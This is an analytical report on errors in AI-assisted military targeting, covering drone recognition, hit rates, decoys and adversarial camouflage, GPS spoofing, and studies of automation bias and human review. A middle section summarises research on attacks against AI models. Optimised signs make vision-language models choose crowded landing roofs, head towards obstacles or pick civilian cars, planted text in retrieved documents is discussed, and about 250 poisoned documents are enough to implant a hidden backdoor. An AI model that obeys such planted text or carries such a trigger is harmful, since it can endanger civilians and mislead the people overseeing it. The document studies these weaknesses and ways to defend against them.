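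A drone that has recognised the right object may still hit an obstacle on the way. Finding a clear path is a separate task from recognising the target, and a camera fixed on the target may give little warning of a cable or wall to the side. The operator of a Ukrainian long-range drone told CSIS that pipes and other structures can block the final approach.

While the link holds, a pilot may be able to correct such errors. CSIS reports that one widely used guidance system lets the pilot make small adjustments after the lock. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't correct even an obvious error, such as the tracker jumping from the lorry to the bus. Designers can have the drone break off the attack when its confidence in the lock drops, but this won't help if the bus matches as clearly as the lorry did.

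### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believed the drone had chosen its own target. According to their account, as summarised by The Insider, operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and in the last stretch it selected an object there by itself, reportedly a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a neighbouring building, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that it hit the wall.

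According to Meduza, investigators found that this drone and others of the same type that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said one minicomputer was not encrypted, so experts could view stored pictures of the terrain and read the code. The officials said the code showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

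There is good evidence that Russia flies drones with cameras, capable computers and no control link. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two unexploded ones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product. But Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone flying a preset route could also lack antennas. A drone could also use the computer only to compare the ground with stored pictures. The claim that these drones choose their own targets therefore depends mostly on the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian experts' description.

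This particular drone's target is even less certain. The drone struck a wall before reaching any target, and the Times published no picture of its wreckage. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. If the onboard computer survived the explosion, a log showing a detected object and a change of course would be much stronger evidence of target recognition.

According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings are confirmed, the attack caused the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider reports her assessment without that condition. Her own study gives a reason for caution. It describes a strike by another Russian drone, the Lancet, that seemed to show AI guidance in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had probably been steering.

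The phrase "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leaves out an important human decision, because people chose the petrol station. According to Rzeczpospolita, local authorities told the Times that the drones tested around Zaporizhzhia had also been sent against fuel pumps and propane tanks. If the developers trained the software to find propane tanks and it found one, the recognition worked as they intended.

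The crash was a navigation failure. With better obstacle avoidance, the drone would have reached the propane tanks, where an explosion might have killed more people. A pilot with live video might have seen the three people and turned away, or might have attacked anyway, but the drone had no link to a pilot.

### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

CSIS reports that automatic guidance raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, each hit would take five to ten drones on average without the guidance and fewer than two with it, which fits the report's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with the military and industry, including companies that sell the guidance, and not from a trial in which the same pilots flew with and without it.

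The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. According to Hunder's *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*, a Ukrainian official said in July 2024 that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, while the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to around 80 per cent. That would roughly double the hit rate of an average unit and multiply a beginner's by up to eight.

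In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published the results of a more formal test in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot touching the controls. Six manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice.

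A drone that hits with probability *p* on each attempt passes such a test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone with a 50 per cent hit rate has an even chance of passing. If all seven designs were equally good, six passes would point to a hit rate of about 76 per cent, in line with the CSIS figures, but the result would be compatible with any rate from about 45 to 96 per cent. The ministry mentions no jamming, camouflage or civilian traffic on the course, so the test gives little information about how often the software would follow the wrong vehicle.

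Ihor Matviyuk told Livingstone that, by his estimate, automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets. This is consistent with the high hit rates, because finding a target is harder than hitting one that a pilot has already marked. If software found 45 per cent of the targets in an area and hit 75 per cent of those, it would hit about a third of all the targets there. CSIS is more optimistic and credits AI with spotting camouflaged equipment that people miss, but it also lists camouflage among the main obstacles to recognition.

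The ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the increase may mostly reflect wider use. More than 70 AI systems now help Ukrainian forces strike targets, and the ministry wants such technology on every drone at the front, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*. None of these figures counts strikes on the wrong object.

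### Wrong labels and faulty code before take-off

A language model can affect a drone that does not carry one. Developers may use it on the ground to label training pictures or write software, and its mistakes can then carry over into the drone's onboard systems. No language model appears at any stage in the accounts of the Zaporizhzhia attack, so they give no basis for blaming one for that crash.

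A detector learns from pictures in which someone has drawn a box around each object and named it. Labelling thousands of frames by hand is slow, and Ukrainian developers retrain their models often to keep up with new camouflage. A vision-language model could label them much faster, but it might make mistakes like those in the Vals AI experiment, such as marking ambulances as targets.

Such errors are easy to overlook when they affect a rare type of object. Suppose a training set contains 2,000 vehicles, 40 of them ambulances, and the model labels 30 of the ambulances "military truck". If every other label is right, 98.5 per cent of the labels are correct, but three-quarters of the ambulances are mislabelled. A reviewer who checked 100 random labels would have about a one in five chance of finding no mistakes. Checking all 40 ambulances would reveal the problem, but the reviewer would have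 to find them without relying on the model's labels.

Random labeling mistakes do less damage, because correct examples of the same object partly outweigh them. Here the mistakes are all of the same kind, so the detector learns to classify most ambulances as military trucks. Small training sets make this worse, because a few dozen wrong labels make up a larger share of the data.

Automated retraining can pass such errors on quickly. Bondar describes a Russian system called Mushtra-E that takes in new pictures, validates them, retrains the detector and redeploys it. It accepts only data from the user's own aircraft. This keeps out pictures an outsider might have altered, but a genuine picture can still have a wrong label.

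Simulated pictures avoid the labelling problem, because the program that draws a scene can also label each object in it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the Zaporizhzhia software had been trained in virtual reality. Training this way risks distribution shift, since a simulated petrol station may lack the parked cars, glare and clutter of a real one.

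Faulty code can cause a wrong identification even when the detector works. Many detectors output a number for each object type, and a separate table turns the number into a name. If a language model writes a table that is off by one line, the program could label every ambulance as the next entry, perhaps "armoured vehicle", with the same confidence score. The program would run normally and pass a test that checked only where the detector drew its boxes. A test in which a person compares each name with a picture of a known object would catch the error.

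Other mistakes show up only when something goes wrong in flight. If the camera freezes for a second, badly written code may keep reporting the target's last position as if it were new, so the lock looks steady while the vehicle drives away. A developer who tests the software only with a perfect video feed would miss this error. In DroneServer's long missions, code that ran without crashing also gave misleading status reports. Human programmers make these mistakes too, and armed forces do not publish defect counts that would show whether language models make them more or less often in drone software.

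## Errors an enemy causes on purpose

Enemies also deliberately cause errors in detectors and language models. An enemy who knows what triggers an error can cause it repeatedly, choose when it happens and target the weakest check.

### Why an average error rate understates the risk

A detector that misses one army truck in ten, at random, would miss an average of two trucks in a convoy of 20, and would almost never miss all 20. If the enemy finds a paint pattern that the detector doesn't recognise and puts it on every truck, the detector may miss the whole convoy. A test on ordinary trucks would still give an error rate of one in ten.

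The average error in a test is

average error = Σ p(x) × e(x)

where p(x) is how often situation x occurs in the test and e(x) is the chance of an error in that situation. A situation that occurs once in 1,000 pictures and always causes an error adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average. An enemy who can create that situation at will can raise p(x) to nearly 1 at one place and time, and the error rate there rises with it.

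Some checks stop working during a mission. If a drone mistakes a decoy for a real target inside a jammed area, its operator can no longer correct it. Extra reviewers also help less against decoys than against random errors, because a decoy built to look right in a picture may fool everyone who relies on that picture.

### Decoys and camouflage

Enemies cause misses with camouflage and false alarms with decoys, mostly during search and identification. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use camouflage and decoys. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes mannequins in uniform beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks, which imitate the teams that protect Russian convoys from drones. The mannequins are probably meant to fool Hornet-2 drones, which reportedly identify targets themselves, but UNN notes that there is no reliable data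 on whether the mannequins work.

The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 mock guns and radars by August 2023, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. The head of Ukraine's air force later said that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and air-defence systems. He was speaking for the side that used the dummies, and his account doesn't show whether software or a person chose them as targets.

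Good decoys lower a detector's precision, and raising the confidence threshold can't fix this. Suppose 10 real gun trucks and 30 dummies stand along a road, and the detector flags 90 per cent of each. Only 9 of its 36 alerts are right. If the dummies receive the same confidence scores as the trucks, a higher threshold removes correct and false alerts at the same rate.

In spring 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the striped trucks no longer look like the detector's training pictures. This is distribution shift that an enemy creates deliberately. Humphreys says developers could retrain the model on thousands of new pictures, but the Russians could then change the paint. Photographs already show one truck with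 swirls instead of stripes.

Training a detector to accept a wider range of appearances risks making it mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which should not label school buses as military. Some of the roads where Ukraine attacks Russian trucks also carry civilian traffic.

Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that the Ukrainian publication Defence Express doubts the stripes matter once a truck is in an operator's sights, especially through a thermal camera. That is probably right for a pilot watching one drone's video. But RFE/RL describes a Hornet operator choosing from objects that AI may have flagged, which could let one person supervise several drones. A busy operator may never look at a striped truck that the software doesn't flag.

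Russia had earlier put tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remarks as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) goes further and says the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. In the quoted remarks, Moore describes a general weakness of the models and doesn't mention any missile that missed.

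### Surfaces designed against a particular detector

People who paint stripes to confuse a detector are guessing what will work. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can instead use a computer to search for a pattern that lowers the detector's confidence. The attacker might get a copy from wreckage, such as the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed such patterns and filmed three cars with and without them. In footage from a building, at a height of about 40 metres, patterns on the cars' roofs reduced the detector's average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. From a drone at about 60 metres, the scores were between 21 and 75 per cent of normal. If the system alerts the operator only to scores above 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would disappear from the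 alerts at the strongest effect, which would lower its score to 0.18. At the weakest effect, its score would fall to about 0.68 and the operator would still be alerted.

The results come from 7,351 video frames, but the frames show only three cars, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. The researchers also attacked YOLOv3, an old detector whose settings they knew completely. In computer-edited pictures, even a random pattern on the roof cut a combined measure of precision and recall from 56 to 20 per cent, while the designed pattern cut it to 6 per cent. Outdoors, they compared patterned cars with bare ones, so part of the effect may come simply from covering the roof. The placement that worked best in edited pictures did worse outdoors, so edited pictures are a poor substitute for real flights.

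An enemy can also fool trackers, the software that keeps a drone on a chosen object during flight or a strike. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested drones that follow a person by keeping the box the tracker draws around that person the same size in the picture. A patterned umbrella made the tracker draw a smaller box, as if the person had moved away, so the drone flew close enough to be caught or to crash.

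In real flights, the method succeeded every time against a drone the researchers had built. It also worked on three commercial models, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, whose software they had not seen. The work mainly concerns drones within 20 metres of the person, far closer than most military surveillance. It still shows that checking for sudden jumps in the tracker's box may not be enough, because Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to keep the box moving smoothly. No public evidence shows that any army has used such a pattern.

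### Signs that a vision-language model obeys

A vision-language model can read writing on a roof and may treat it as an instruction, whereas an object detector processes it only as a visual pattern. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this in *CHAI* (2025), using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly downloadable InternVL. In one task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one. GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof when there was no sign, but chose it in 73 per cent of trials with a sign the researchers had optimised. The rate was 71 per cent on pictures they had not used to design the sign.

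Plain black-and-white signs succeeded in only about 26 per cent of trials, so a safety test that used them would have found about a third of the risk from an attacker willing to experiment.

The researchers also ran the landing in a flight simulator, where the view changed as the drone moved. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it chose a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs. They did not fly a real drone. In tests on a small robotic car, printed signs led GPT-4o to direct the car towards an obstacle in 88 or 93 per cent of trials, depending on where the sign was, compared with 4 per cent without one. One answer included both a warning that the car could collide and an instruction to proceed anyway because of the sign.

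In a third task, closer to military identification, a detector found the cars in an aerial picture and the vision-language model had to pick the one that matched a description of a police car. False lettering on a civilian car led GPT-4o to pick it in 92 per cent of trials. A model that relies this heavily on lettering could mistake a civilian lorry with a false military marking for a military vehicle.

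Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured much lower rates. Their text often told the model to do something unrelated to its task, whereas the signs in *CHAI* answered the question the model was already considering. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a test of 12 vision-language models for wearable devices, planted text worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give directions, which supports this explanation.

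Some signs warn of real dangers, so a model shouldn't ignore all writing. GPT-5 mostly ignored both misleading and useful text in Chang and colleagues' tests. Their defence uses three calls to the model. The first copies out any text in the picture, the second judges whether that text is a legitimate warning or an attempt to change the task, and the third makes the plan. The table gives results for GPT-4o when it edited photographs. The model counted as following the text if the text drew its plan away from the user's order.

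| Defence | Misleading text followed, plain wording | Misleading text followed, strongest wording | Useful text followed, plain wording | Useful text followed, strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 29% | 56% | 53% |
| Filter that removes all instructions in the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate reading, judging and planning | 1% | 1% | 99% | 86% |

Across seven models, the three-step defence reduced the average success rate of plain misleading text to about 2.5 per cent. It needs three calls to the model instead of one, which would add seconds on a drone. When an attacker could alter the image file itself, 34 to 56 per cent of attacks still succeeded against the defence. The evidence for drones is a single simulated landing, in which the defence compared a "safe to land" sign with the people visible on the roof and rejected the sign.

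Both papers used models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better or worse. Nobody has publicly documented such a sign in war. Small attack drones rarely carry a model that could read one, but an analyst at a command post might give a vision-language model a picture that contains one.

### Planted text in documents

Text in the documents a language model retrieves can also affect planning, decisions and reports. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes tampering with an order from planting text in the robot's surroundings. Planted text leaves the order intact but adds a false instruction to the robot's observations. Text inserted into a retrieved document works in much the same way. The planners that Han and colleagues describe can draw on maps, regulations, weather reports, old flight logs and mission documents, so anyone who can change one of these may be able to influence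 a route.

Intelligence work is more exposed, because analysts deliberately collect material that an enemy wrote. A captured file might contain an instruction to leave a building out of any summary, or a lie, such as a statement that the building closed last year. If the software marks retrieved text as data and the model treats it that way, the instruction has no effect. But this protection doesn't stop the lie, just as it wouldn't stop an outdated database entry.

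Limiting what the model can trigger helps against both mistakes and attacks. A model that can only draft a report can't change a drone's route, even if a planted document contains instructions to do so. External flight limits, such as DroneServer's geofence, also apply to bad commands from either source. There are no public figures on how often planted documents mislead military decision aids, and no confirmed case from a war.

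### False satellite-navigation signals

A navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so a transmitter that imitates them with tiny timing errors can shift the calculated position by tens of metres. This is called spoofing, and it mainly affects the drone's flight. Spoofing gives the drone's software a wrong position that looks valid, whereas the software detects the loss of signals when a jammer blocks them.

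If the calculated position is 300 metres too far west, the drone will fly 300 metres too far east to reach its next point. The validator and the geofence use the same position, so neither detects the error. During the search, the error can also place a correctly recognised tank on the map where a house stands.

Humphreys' group at the University of Texas demonstrated spoofing in a real flight in 2012, when false signals made a hovering helicopter drone descend until a safety pilot took over. This single demonstration shows that spoofing can work but not how often it does. The encrypted signals available to military receivers are much harder to imitate. Ukrainian officials have also described using false signals to send Russian attack drones off course.

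The drone can check its satellite position against its motion sensors, which would expose a sudden jump of 300 metres. A false drift of one metre a second would take five minutes to cover the same distance and might be hard to distinguish from the sensors' own errors. Some Ukrainian drones match the ground below with stored pictures, which gives them a position that doesn't depend on radio signals.

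### Corrupted training data

An enemy could also cause errors before the mission begins. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that supports a moratorium on military AI, warns that weaknesses in the supply chain could let outsiders change training data or a model's parameters, but it offers no measurements. In principle, altered pictures could train a detector to ignore any vehicle that carries a certain mark. The detector could pass tests that didn't include the mark but fail to detect a marked vehicle during search or identification.

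In the best-known measurement, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden fault in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The fault made a model write nonsense after a trigger phrase. Nonsense is much simpler to produce than a believable false statement about a target, so the number may not carry over to intelligence reports or image detectors.

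An enemy may be able to use dummies to corrupt a detector's training data without access to any files. If a crew records a burnt dummy as a destroyed truck, its picture can enter the next training set with the wrong label. Accepting pictures only from a force's own aircraft, as Russia's Mushtra-E system does, wouldn't prevent this. Developers can record where each picture came from and retest every new version of the detector on a separate set of pictures that people have labelled. There are no confirmed public cases of an enemy corrupting a military detector's training data, and no public figures on how well these precautions work.

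### Comparing sensors and asking a person

Using several sensors helps because a method that deceives one may not deceive another. Paint, for example, doesn't hide an engine's heat, as Libertad Digital points out. Suppose a dummy vehicle fools a camera 90 per cent of the time and a thermal sensor 10 per cent. If the two fail independently, the dummy fools both 9 per cent of the time. If it contains a heater and fools the thermal sensor 90 per cent of the time too, this rises to 81 per cent.

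El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) describes Chinese-made inflatable decoys that Russia uses in Ukraine to imitate aircraft, armoured vehicles and air-defence systems. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers say that certain models imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, and that shelters they also sell give off heat as if they held vehicles. No published test shows how often these products deceive a drone with several sensors.

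When sensors disagree, the software can send the case to a person, who may have other reports or more time to look. But the enemy can add to that person's workload with cheap decoys. According to El Español, one purpose of the decoys is to make Ukraine spend intelligence resources on checking every target. At five minutes each, checking 200 decoys would take one analyst almost 17 hours.

A drone that has lost its link can't receive instructions from an operator, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when its sensors disagree. If it is set to break off, the enemy can sometimes stop an attack just by repainting the target. If it is set to continue, it may hit a dummy, or a civilian vehicle that one of its sensors had correctly recognised.

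## How often people catch the model's mistakes

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing when a model's output is wrong. Experiments with simple tasks suggest that people resist most wrong advice when they can check it against a picture, but less than half of it when they have only their memory.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by accepting the label "military truck" on a baker's van. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records before the Minab strike, which would be an example of this second kind.

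The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Distrust may be only part of the explanation, because Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the shootdown among accidents that flaws in software development and procurement helped cause.

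People are more likely to accept wrong advice when they are short of time, have other tasks to attend to, or are used to the tool being right. An analyst who has ten seconds for each alert, or three other screens to watch, can't reopen the original video. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments, which found that people accepted wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong once in 200 alerts, an analyst who checks 100 a day will see no errors on most days.

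Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that researchers at Wharton, a US business school, found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Even a careful officer who receives only a summary has no independent evidence to compare it with.

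### Advice about an unknown aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. The time limit in those ten rounds was 10 or 7 seconds.

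In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Recommendations were randomly correct or incorrect.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent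 of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

About half of the recommendations were correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The follow-up experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, separately measured what happened when the AI was wrong.

In May 2025, 236 cadets did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to work out the right answer. The survey participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent.

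Both figures look low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where its advice was wrong, the rates were about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These rates still include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had no correct answer to give up.

Cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two options. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, a rough estimate is that wrong advice made cadets who started with the right answer abandon it about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the public.

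The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups, at 44 to 45 per cent, and much more common than automation bias. This result is doubtful because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would have had about 524 rounds with advice, and the reported count is 516, which is almost all of them. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms.

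The paper also reports inconsistent switching rates. Its summary tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust more closely matched how reliable the advice was. One reason is that cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time for an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between them. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the "well tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so they were responding to a label. The same habit could lead officers to trust a tool too much because it did well in tests, even if those tests were in a different climate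 or terrain from the one where they use it.

West Point teaches all cadets about AI and military decisions, which may explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets were also better at the task and took part three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar. Within each group, knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

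### A robot that gave random advice

People deferred to the AI much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of its two experiments, 135 undergraduates took part in a series of simulated drone flights. At each destination, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had.

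After participants gave their first answer, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The robot didn't actually analyse the pictures, and it disagreed at random in half of the trials. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

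When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 54 per cent of their final answers were right. If their first answers were equally accurate in those trials, participants gave up slightly more than half of their correct answers.

A second experiment with 423 people online compared three on-screen machines. Participants reversed their answers in 68 per cent of cases when a talking humanoid gave a different answer, and in 65 per cent when a plain machine displayed one in a text box. Most of the effect therefore occurs without a face or a voice, so it is more relevant to ordinary software.

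The robot's agreement also affected participants, raising their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale even though its opinion contained no information. A commander who hears that "the analyst and the AI agree" may likewise become more confident without good reason.

It would be unfair to call all of these participants careless, because they never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and many were unsure of their own memory. Those who changed their answer had initially rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept theirs. Few people would have noticed that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have. The random robot disagreed in six of the 12 trials, while a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would still have disagreed in about four with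 a person who was right 72 per cent of the time.

The researchers say their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. A real analyst can usually replay the video. The experiments are more relevant when the evidence is no longer available, such as when a vehicle has driven under trees and only the software's label remains.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, trained crews accepted wrong classifications from Patriot, an American air-defence system. Its software classified radar tracks by fixed rules rather than with a modern AI model, and in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it.

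According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. In one case, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that attacks radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In the other, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the weapon it launched destroyed a US Navy F-18.

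The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a human check. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When radar interference created the false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. The units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The check failed because the officer had forgotten, or had never known, that the software would fire once a launcher was ready.

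Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, attributes trust in the system partly to its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. He warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. He thinks the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare its crews to supervise it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, but Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had followed their training. The Defense Science Board likewise found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

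The crews therefore trusted the machine partly because they were instructed to, and teaching individuals to be sceptical has little effect if their procedures tell them to accept the machine's classification. They also trusted it because they had little independent evidence. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft worked very poorly, and some batteries had weak links even to their own headquarters.

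Patriot units also faced the base-rate problem that affects object detectors. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, misclassifying even one in a million would produce two errors.

Automation helped against real missiles. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley accepts that people have too little time to control each step of an engagement with a ballistic missile. But 2 of the 11 engagements he counts hit friendly aircraft. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control.

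### Errors in plans made by AI

In a series of US Air Force exercises called DASH, military staff solve the same simulated problems with and without planning tools built by software companies. In the second exercise, in 2025, people produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as the wrong type of sensor for the weather.

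The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as being as accurate as people. It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and at 90 per cent, 600 would be wrong. A person who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours to check them.

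In the third exercise, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners'. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains why the comparison favours the software. The organisers deliberately gave the planners unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and an hour under pressure. The company that made the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, none of which was ready for operational use.

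Organisers saw no hallucinations, but the exercise was less suited to finding the kind of error Claude had described because the simulation did not fully include weather. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

If staff under pressure produce workable plans only half the time, they may also struggle to find the three faulty plans in every hundred that the best tool produces. One participant told Henley that some AI outputs were "about 80% solutions" that people could build on, and that her trust in the tools grew as she used them. The exercise didn't measure how many errors she or her colleagues caught.

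Later exercises have not filled this gap. In July 2026, the Air Force reported faster decisions in an exercise held that May, but analysis of the exercise was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another exercise that collected data on operators' workload, but reports no count of errors made or caught.

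### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a decision aid makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the errors removes 35 and leaves 15. If a second reviewer also catches 70 per cent and works independently, 4.5 remain on average. In general,

errors left = errors at the start × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

where c₁ is the share the first reviewer catches, and c₂ is the share the second catches among the errors the first one missed. It is tempting to use 70 per cent for both because each reviewer scores 70 per cent when tested alone. That is correct only if the errors the first reviewer misses are no harder for the second to find.

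The errors that one reviewer misses are often harder for the next to find. Suppose a model makes 50 errors, and 35 are visible in the files, such as a summary that contradicts its own sources. The other 15 come from an outdated record that every file repeats. Each reviewer who works from those files finds the same 35, or 70 per cent, so a second or third reviewer finds none of the remaining 15. If the second reviewer instead had recent pictures that exposed 70 per cent of the outdated entries, the number left would fall to 4.5.

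| Review of 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong | Errors left on average |
|---|---|
| No review | 50 |
| One reviewer, who catches 70% | 15 |
| A second, independent reviewer, who also catches 70% | 4.5 |
| A second reviewer who defers to the first and catches only 30% of the rest | 10.5 |
| A second reviewer who relies on the same outdated record | 15 |

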